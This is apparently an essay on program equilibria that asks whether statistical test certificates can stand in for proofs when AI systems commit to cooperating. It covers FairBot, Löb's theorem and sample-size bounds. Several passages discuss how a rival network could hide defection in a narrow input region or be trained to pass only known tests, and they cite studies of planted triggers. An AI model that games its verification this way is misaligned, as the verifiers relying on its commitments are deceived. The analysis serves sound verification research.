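# Statistical certificates in place of deductive proof for AI cooperation commitments

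## Cooperation between programs that can inspect each other

Open-source game theory studies games played by computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. Its best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do badly because neither has a reason to cooperate. Two programs that read each other's code can both end up cooperating if each is written to cooperate when it finds a mathematical proof that the other will. The result is relevant to AI systems because they are programs that developers could in principle let each other inspect. However, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and proving what a large neural network will do is infeasible. Statistical evidence is easier to obtain, since a developer can run a rival's network a million times and count how often it defects. Whether such a count can replace a proof depends on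 what role the proof plays in the original result.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the game these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
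| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the usual notation, the payoffs are R = 2 for mutual cooperation, T = 3 for defecting alone, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating alone.

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns one more point either way. The same holds for the column player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Howard added that defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 1. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because the player who made it still gains a point by breaking it. Playing the game a fixed number of times doesn't change it either. Both players will defect in the last round, so they have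 no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

All this assumes that the payoffs in the table include everything that matters to the players. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used the same numbers and explicitly stated that if defecting also damaged a player's reputation, the payoffs would have to include that damage, and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

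### Program games

Howard started from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's argument that two perfectly rational players in identical positions will reason their way to the same choice. Each can therefore expect the other to match its choice, and so should cooperate. Howard thought this "clearly an unusual argument" and did not want to settle the questions it raises about free will and causation. He replaced the people with programs, each of which receives the text of its opponent's program as data and then chooses. He credited the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their entire program) written on their foreheads. As his paper went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

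Tennenholtz (2004) later introduced the name and the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

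In a program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. The first player's program, π₁, takes the second player's program, π₂, as input and outputs an action. π₂ does the same with π₁ as input, and the payoff table turns the two actions into payoffs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the opponent's stays the same. This is the ordinary Nash condition applied to the choice of programs. The definition also requires that the programs eventually stop and act. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a programming language without loops.

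The *match* is the actual interaction between the programs, as opposed to any test beforehand. The *verifier* is the player who checks the other player's program before the match, and the *rival* is the player whose program is checked. When both players make their cooperation conditional, each fills both roles.

### CliqueBot

The simplest program that exploits this setting is now called CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

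Suppose one player has submitted CliqueBot. If the rival submits an exact copy, both programs cooperate and the rival gets 2. If the rival submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and the rival gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The copy is the best reply, so two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). The rival cannot get the temptation payoff of 3, because it would have to submit different code to defect against a cooperating CliqueBot, and CliqueBot would detect the difference before acting. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

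Howard showed how a program can recognize a copy of itself without containing its whole text, which would have to contain itself, and so on forever. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. He also calculated how five copies of this program would score in a tournament with five programs that always defect, where every program plays every other once. Each defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recognizing program gets 2 points from each of its four games against copies of itself and 1 from each of its five games against defectors, for a total of 13.

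Programs that can inspect each other can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld, who works on these games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in which one program cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 2.4 and the second only 1.2. The second still has no reason to change its program, because the first would then always defect, leaving the second with at most 1.

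CliqueBot's main flaw is that it compares source code rather than behavior. Adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the computer ignores comments. Critch notes that the same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Howard had already noted in 1988 that a few extra spaces create a new type, and that programs of each type cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the game. The rest of the code can then differ, but the players must still agree on the wording of the subroutine, which is hard for people who write their programs separately.

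In later work, programs check how an opponent behaves instead of comparing its text with their own. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Grounded FairBot usually runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Both can cooperate with a program whose text is completely different from their own.

### When the program is a neural network

A trained neural network counts as a program for the purposes of the theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) lists model weights, along with software code and company bylaws, among what can serve as a player's program. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Together with the network's layout, they determine its output on every input, so a rival who hands over the weights has in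 that sense disclosed its whole program.

CliqueBot's approach also applies to this case, with the same defect. Two copies of one model can recognize each other by comparing weights, and such copies will often meet, but models from different developers will never match. Even a single network can be stored as many different files, because reordering its hidden units changes the order of the weights but not the network's behavior. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) uses this kind of reordering to stop AI systems from passing a benchmark by memorizing the positions of particular weights. Howard's remedy does not help either, because a network does not normally contain a separate subroutine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that a verifier could extract and compare.

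A test of behavior runs into a different difficulty when a neural network itself chooses the action, because the network's condition for defecting, if it has one, is spread over millions or billions of numbers. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as its example of a program about whose output it may be impossible to prove anything. In ordinary code, the condition for defecting is written down somewhere, and a patient reader can find it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models played by writing such code, and they could also predict and classify the strategies in it. If AI systems always committed themselves through short programs of this kind, the older theory would apply more or less directly.

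A language model can learn some things about a network from its weights alone. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the language model GPT-6 Astra, given the 17,253 weights of a small network and no tools, identified the game the network had learned to play (Breakout) with 99% confidence. But the same model could not tell from the weights of two language models which one was sycophantic, that is, disposed to agree with its user. This question is much closer to the one a verifier would ask, because a disposition to defect is more like sycophancy than like knowing how to play Breakout. GPT-6 Astra could identify the sycophantic model once it had access to their attention patterns, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) recounts, but a network produces those patterns only when it runs.

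In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks of 433 to 4,801 parameters to apply four rules to requests for radiotherapy plans. They planted flaws in some of the networks and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to find them from the weights alone. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It did worse at the two tasks that matter most for a commitment, finding only one of three hidden triggers and clearing only two of five sound networks without being pressed for an answer. Nusrat and Nusrat concluded that the method cannot yet certify a network as correct. The networks were several orders of magnitude smaller than a modern language model.

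Formal verification can settle such questions for small networks, either by proving that a network meets an exact specification or by finding an input on which it fails. The computation required rises steeply with the size of the network. Program games add a further difficulty because the network's input is the opponent's whole program, which may be another network of the same size.

### Proofs and statistical certificates

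A deductive proof is a chain of steps from axioms to a conclusion, each of which a computer can check. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then the conclusion holds in every case that it quantifies over. It implies nothing about other cases. A statistical certificate is a weaker kind of statement with three parts: a distribution of inputs, an upper bound on how often the program defects on inputs from that distribution, and a level of confidence. Here is one of each, about the same program N and the same set of inputs X:

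- *Proof:* "For every input in X, N cooperates."
- *Certificate:* "On inputs drawn uniformly at random from X, N defects less than once in 1,000 times, with 95% confidence."

The 95% means that if N's true defection rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the testing procedure would wrongly produce this certificate at most 5% of the time.

Nusrat and Nusrat ran three networks without planted flaws on 416,809 test requests and counted 3, 1 and 0 wrong decisions, which stand in for defections here. For the network with no errors, the count supports a certificate that it errs on fewer than 7.2 requests in a million from that test mixture, with 95% confidence, but does not establish that it is right on every request. No sound system could prove that the network with three errors is always right, because it isn't, but that network can still get a certificate with a looser bound of about 19 in a million.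 Much of the appeal of certificates for neural networks is that they allow for a few odd failures, which are normal in such networks.

The same tolerance is also a weakness of these certificates, because a network can meet a bound on its average error and still fail on every input in a small region. Some of the networks with planted flaws had learned to let through a type of request that they should have stopped, but only when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters. In a uniform draw over the permitted ranges, about one request in 400 is of that type and has a volume in that range. A network that failed on all of those requests and no others would have an error rate of about 0.25%, so a certificate of "below 1%" would be true. A Prisoner's Dilemma match is a single input, and a rival that wanted to defect would try to make it fall in such a region.

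Several people have wondered whether something weaker than proof would do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that FairBot's test is all or nothing, while an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld doubted that one can prove things about many practical programs. His host, Daniel Filan, treated the proofs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and hoped that the logic behind FairBot would carry over from proofs to beliefs, "which it may or may not."

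The remaining questions are which of the proof's functions a statistical certificate can take over, and at what error rate. The proof protects the verifier from two mistakes. A verifier who accepts a program that then defects gets 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection, and one who rejects a program that would have cooperated may lose the 2 that each would get from mutual cooperation. The proof also deters defection. CliqueBot makes it impossible for a rival to get the payoff of 3, whereas under a certificate a defecting program can get it with the same probability that it passes the check. Finally, when two programs are each waiting for assurance about the other, the proof lets cooperation start.

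## What a proof contributes to Löbian cooperation

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that could work out which opponents will cooperate. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, they describe FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can express statements about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers.

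FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and so has no proof. These two cases are easy, but FairBot against another FairBot is hard.

### Two FairBots

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only once it has a proof that the other will, and neither is told to go first. Defection seems the more likely outcome because the proof would apparently have to show that the first program finds a proof that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end, which no finite proof could do. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument. *Cooperative and uncooperative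 institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reported that about 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty predicted defection, even after five minutes of discussion.

The two programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic proves "if □P, then P", where □P means "P has a proof", then it also proves P. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the claim seems harmless for a sound system to prove about any statement.

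Take two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows:

1. If □A, then B, because the second program would find the proof of A and cooperate. Likewise, if □B, then A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
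4. Step 3 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each program finds the half about its opponent and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The programs can use different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself, as Critch and colleagues explain. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then C." Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combined with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of C. The FairBots are looking for exactly such a proof, so they cooperate and C is true. This reasoning shows that if Ψ has a proof, then C. But that is what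 Ψ states, so the reasoning is a proof of Ψ, and C follows. (Payor's lemma, a related result, needs no self-referential sentence.)

Two FairBots get 2 points each, and neither player gains by switching to another program. A rival that defects against FairBot gets at most 1, because FairBot defects too.

### Proofs of limited length

A search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find, so FairBot as described could not run on a computer. Critch's limited version, FairBotₖ, looks only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Later work calls this version DUPOC or DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

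If the limit is too low, FairBotₖ will defect against some programs that would have cooperated, but it will never cooperate with a defector. The opposite default is more dangerous. Critch and colleagues also studied CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a high limit, two CUPODs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem applies to the statement that they defect. Each gets 1, whereas two FairBots get 2 each, even though CUPOD seems more generous.

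The theorem behind these results is a version of Löb's for proofs of limited length. Critch proved it in 2016, and it appeared in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Write □[n] P for "P has a proof of at most n characters" and ⊢ for "the system proves". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

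> If ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold t such that ⊢ for all k > t, p(k).

In words, if the system can prove that any proof of p(k) of at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true, then it can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) is k. The program would find any proof of up to k characters and then cooperate, which makes p(k) true. So FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for every sufficiently large k.

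How fast f must grow depends on how many characters two steps require. Writing out the number k takes about log k characters, so adapting a general proof to a particular k takes about that many. The system must also be able to prove that a given proof exists, as in the argument about Ψ, and this second proof may be longer than the first. Critch expected it to be longer by only a constant factor in practical proof systems. In that case, f only has to grow faster than log k, which k easily does.

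Two FairBots with very different limits pose a further problem. A proof about an opponent has to write out the opponent's limit, and a very large number may not fit within the smaller program's budget. Critch therefore let the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. A program Aₖ is *G-fair*, for some increasing function G, if

> ⊢ □[k + G(length of opponent's code)] (the opponent cooperates with Aₖ) → Aₖ cooperates with the opponent.

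Aₖ cooperates if some proof of the opponent's cooperation fits within k characters plus an allowance, G(ℓ), that depends on the length ℓ of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once k is above a threshold for both. G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies Critch's condition if proving that a proof exists takes at most a constant multiple of the original proof's length. The allowance is then 7 million characters for an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, and 7 × 10²⁰ for a file of ten billion characters, which is modest for a large neural network.

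### The four jobs of the proof

The proof does four separate jobs in this argument.

A proof covers the match itself, because FairBot proves what this particular opponent does when given FairBot's code, the same input the opponent will receive in the match. There is no test distribution, so there is no question of whether the match resembles the test. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their choices at the same moment. Neither could print "defect" and still count on the other's cooperation, even though the printout itself has no effect on the other. A program that would print "defect" is a different program, and the other FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. Like every other method of checking a program in advance, this assumes that the opponent runs the code it disclosed.

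If the proof system is sound, anything FairBot proves about its opponent is true. So whenever FairBot cooperates, its opponent does too, and FairBot can't be exploited. This holds for every opponent, including one designed to deceive FairBot, and for every limit k. FairBot's false acceptance rate, the probability that a program that will defect against it passes its check, is therefore zero. Its false rejection rate, the probability that a program that would cooperate fails the check, can be high. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot doesn't reward cooperative opponents whose "spaghetti code" is too tangled to analyze.

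A sound proof can establish a probability as well as a certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least 0.5 and the limit on the proof search is high enough, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.99, that is at least 98%. Each program may occasionally defect, but the bound on how often it does so is proved, whereas the bound given by a statistical certificate may be wrong.

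The third job is to resolve the circular condition. If the programs ran each other's code instead, they would never finish, because each run would start another. Löb's theorem lets both programs cooperate without either going first. It also works for weaker conditions. CIMCIC, another program of Critch and colleagues, looks only for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, and CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot. These results depend on the proof system's ability to prove that its own proofs exist, and it isn't obvious that anything similar holds for statistical evidence.

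Finally, anyone can recheck a proof. Finding one may take a very long search, but checking it takes time roughly in proportion to its length. A rival could therefore hand over a proof that it will cooperate, and the verifier could check it without trusting the rival or knowing how it found the proof. Both players can also check the same text, so each knows what evidence the other has.

### What bounded proof still costs

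Critch and colleagues assumed the simplest possible search, which checks every string of characters in alphabetical order to see whether it is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. But the theorem holds for any search order, so two FairBots that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a FairBot with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, but left building one as an open problem. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues still considered the full search impractical, and they proved theorems about what their programs do instead of running them.

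A harder problem arises when an opponent cooperates only because one of its own searches fails. Barasz and colleagues met an early form of this problem when they tried to improve on FairBot, which scores 2 against CooperateBot when it could score 3 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects against CooperateBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but only because it fails to find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that this search fails, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do. PrudentBot therefore checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot in a stronger system, which adds an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

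Whether a proof of at most k characters exists is a finite question, so the system can always settle it, but proving the answer may take far more than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against itself. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. AntiBot therefore defects, but no proof of at most k characters shows that it does, since its search would have found one. So a proof within the limit can't always show what a program does when its search fails.

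This affects even very simple opponents. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, another name for CUPOD. It first searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against FairBot this search always fails, so CupodTrollBot always cooperates. To verify this, FairBot needs a proof of at most k characters that a search of up to k characters fails. If there is one, both cooperate. Otherwise FairBot defects, and CupodTrollBot still cooperates and gets 0.

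Nobody knows which of these happens. Duclaux and colleagues trace the question to an open problem about proof length, which they call the bounded consistency problem. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any given n. Logicians have shown that the proof must have length at least n raised to some small positive power, but they do not know whether a length of about n is enough. If FairBot could verify CupodTrollBot's cooperation within its limit, a length of about n would be enough.

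Critch and colleagues asked what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same high limit. Duclaux and colleagues answered this by noticing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CUPOD's, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Since FairBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects, so it gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

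### A machine-checked version

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that, with a high enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID defects against everyone. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is automatically true. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore cause it to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect.

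Duclaux and colleagues reduced the risk of such errors by writing the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization, from November 2026, has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents wrote most of it, but this doesn't affect its reliability, since Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. About 96,000 of the lines show that whenever the system has a proof, it can also prove that this proof exists, and that the second proof's length is bounded. Critch had considered it reasonable to assume that the second proof is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues could prove only a bound that grows with the 16th power of the first proof's length, but this is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem, which uses the bound only for proofs far shorter than k.

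Duclaux and colleagues' main table covers all 78 pairings of 12 programs. They settle 69, and the other nine depend on questions at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem. The programs are only a few lines long and consist of steps such as "search for a proof of this" and "run the opponent". None of them is a trained network, and Duclaux and colleagues describe closing the gap between such toy programs and large language models as a major task for future work.

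### Proofs about trained networks

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual task in formal verification as proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region. Most often, the property is that small changes to an image never change how the network classifies it. The fastest methods calculate a range that is certain to contain the output, but the range may be too wide to settle the question. Exact methods divide the region into smaller and smaller cases, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An annual competition, most recently covered in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), compares the available tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International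 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network in the previous round had 138 million parameters, and that the tools had to check what happened when between one and all 150,528 of its input values changed slightly. The benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the networks for classifying sentences had about 4,000.

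A verifier that knew the exact input could prove the statement "This model will cooperate in this match" by running the model once. But it may not know the exact wording in advance, and if the rival's choice depends on running the verifier's program in turn, the run may never end. A proof would then have to cover every input that the match might involve. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. It is also hard to state what the proof should show. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard language for neural network verification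 tools describes properties as limits on a network's input and output numbers, and can refer to only one network at a time. A mutual commitment involves two networks, and no one has a formula for which numbers count as cooperating.

Even a successful proof might not apply to the model that plays. Most tools analyze a converted copy of the network and assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its numbers. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rounding errors defeated a robustness guarantee. The TorchLean system represents networks in Lean so that Lean can check the results of other verification tools, but it still assumes that the code running on graphics processors is correct. The circular condition requires a further proof. Löb's theorem starts from the fact that the agent will cooperate if it finds a suitable proof. This is clear from FairBot's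 code, but for a trained network it would have to be proved for every text that contains such a proof.

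## Certificates from random testing

A verifier can produce a statistical certificate in four steps:

1. The rival hands over its network and can no longer change it.
2. The verifier chooses a test distribution, which is a rule for drawing inputs at random. In a program game, each input is the text of a possible opponent.
3. The verifier draws n inputs independently, runs the network on each and counts k defections.
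4. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the defection rate d, with confidence 1 − η. Here η is the largest chance of certifying a false bound that the verifier will accept.

The rival must not know the test inputs in advance, or it could train its network to cooperate on exactly those. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a similar rule to filters that screen requests to an AI system, using one set of examples to write a filter's instructions and a separate set to certify how many attacks the filter misses.

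### The number of tests

Suppose the network defects on a fraction d of the test distribution. One random test shows no defection with probability 1 − d, and n independent tests show none with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. To certify a rate below d after a spotless run, the verifier needs such a run to be unlikely when the true rate is d or higher:

> (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ η, so n ≥ ln(1/η) / −ln(1 − d) ≈ ln(1/η) / d

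The approximation works because −ln(1 − d) is very close to d when d is small. At 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the verifier needs about 3/d tests. A bound of d = 0.001 requires 2,995 tests, and a bound of d = 0.000001 requires about 3 million.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the bound. If 13,809 tests all pass, the verifier can certify d < 0.001 with a one-in-a-million chance of error. That is less than five times the number of tests needed for 95% confidence, whereas a bound 1,000 times lower takes 1,000 times as many tests.

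Three million runs are feasible, at least for smaller models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five language models, or 3.13 million responses per model. But these responses would not support a bound of one in a million, because the formula requires independent draws from the test distribution and the responses came from only 313 inputs. Repeating an input only measures how much the network's random choices vary on that input.

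### When some tests find defections

A few defections don't rule out a certificate. The standard bound for this case dates from a 1934 paper by the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson. If k of n tests find a defection, the upper bound u is the solution of

> Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = η

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer defections if the true rate is u. Any rate above u would make such a low count even less likely. With k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = η, the spotless case. Software usually computes u as the 1 − η quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

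This formula gives the bound of about 19 in a million for Nusrat and Nusrat's network with three errors in 416,809 tests. The network with one error gets a bound of about 11 in a million. For a certificate of "below 0.1%" at 95% confidence, the verifier needs the following numbers of tests:

| Defections found | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |
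| 10 | about 17,000 |

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because, as *COIN* (2025) explains, its true confidence is never lower than the stated level. It is often higher, which makes the bound looser than necessary, a drawback that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also notes. The common alternative, which treats the count as normally distributed, is worse. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) found that the simplest interval of this kind contained the true value less often than its stated 95%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval almost always contained it more than 95% of the time. When there are no defections, the simple formula gives a margin of error of zero, so a single test without defections would appear to certify that the network never defects.

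### "Probably approximately correct"

In machine learning, a guarantee of this form is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the error, here the defection rate d that the certificate allows. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − η, which is below 1 because the draw of test inputs may be unlucky. Error and confidence are separate, so a verifier can be 99.9% confident of a loose bound or 90% confident of a tight one.

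Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to one fixed model and one fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. They point out that sampling gives a useless lower bound of zero when no harmful response turns up. Their method searches the tree of possible responses and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds, which gives a proven lower bound on the probability of harm. This method could prove that a rival's network sometimes defects, but a verifier who wants to cooperate needs an upper bound on the probability of defection.

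PAC-Bayes bounds sound similar but describe a learning procedure instead of a finished network. The procedure starts with a probability distribution P over networks, which the developer must choose before seeing the training data. Training on n examples turns P into another distribution, Q. If the networks in Q make no errors on the training data, then with confidence 1 − η their average error rate R on new data satisfies

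> R ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/η)) / n

where KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P. If this distance is 5,000 and there are a million training examples, the bound is about 0.5%. A million spotless tests of one finished network give a bound of 0.0003%. The attraction of PAC-Bayes is that it needs no separate test data.

A verifier needs a bound on the finished network, because only that network plays the match. If R is 0.1%, one in every 1,000 networks drawn from Q could defect every time, and a rival that trained many networks could submit that one. PAC-Bayes bounds for single networks assume that the developer drew the network from Q at random. The verifier would also have to trust the rival's account of how it trained the network, whereas a certificate from testing requires only the network itself.

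### Stopping early

If a verifier plans 2,995 tests and finds one defection, continuing to 4,740, the number that the table gives for one defection, would not give a certificate with 95% confidence. The extension gives the network a second chance to pass, so a network with a true defection rate of 0.1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the verifier also allows an extension after a second defection, that network passes 9.4% of the time.

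Checking results repeatedly raises the error rate of standard statistical methods. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six equally good models answered questions while the tester checked the results 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly found differences between the models in 30% to 51% of runs. A test designed for repeated checks did so in 1.6%. When the tester checked only once, at a time planned in advance, the standard methods stayed below 5%.

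A tester who wants to stop at any time can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide after each question whether the estimate is good enough. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) shows how to convert any test with a fixed sample size into one that allows early stopping. At each step, the procedure calculates the probability that the full test would reject the hypothesis.

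In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) evaluated 206 vision-language models with 80% less testing by stopping once each score was accurate to within 2.5 percentage points. However, they were estimating benchmark scores, and their method assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for events that happen once in 1,000 tests.

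When defections are rare, sequential testing mostly saves time on networks that defect too often. At 95% confidence, a valid procedure needs at least 2,995 tests without a defection to certify a defection rate below 0.1%, because a network with a rate of exactly 0.1% would get through a shorter series without defecting more than 5% of the time. But a verifier that accepts only networks with no observed defections can stop at the first one, so a network that defects 1% of the time fails after about 100 tests on average.

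Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, also saves time on good networks that occasionally defect. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) explains that the test compares two separate rates. Suppose the acceptable defection rate is 0.01% and the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. The verifier keeps a score that starts at zero, drops by 0.0009 after each clean test and rises by 2.3 after each defection. The network passes if the score falls to −3.0 and fails if it rises to about 2.9. This takes about 4,200 tests on average for a network at the acceptable rate and about 2,500 for one at the unacceptable rate. A procedure that fixes the number of tests in advance needs about 6,290 for similar error rates. A network that never defects needs about 3,330 tests under Wald's method, slightly more than under the simple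 rule.

### VeriFair and RNN-ProVe

Wald's test distinguishes between two rates with a gap between them, so it cannot determine whether a rate is above or below a single threshold. Bastani and colleagues therefore built VeriFair, which keeps sampling until the range around its estimate lies entirely on one side of the threshold. They used it to check whether a classifier treats two groups of people similarly.

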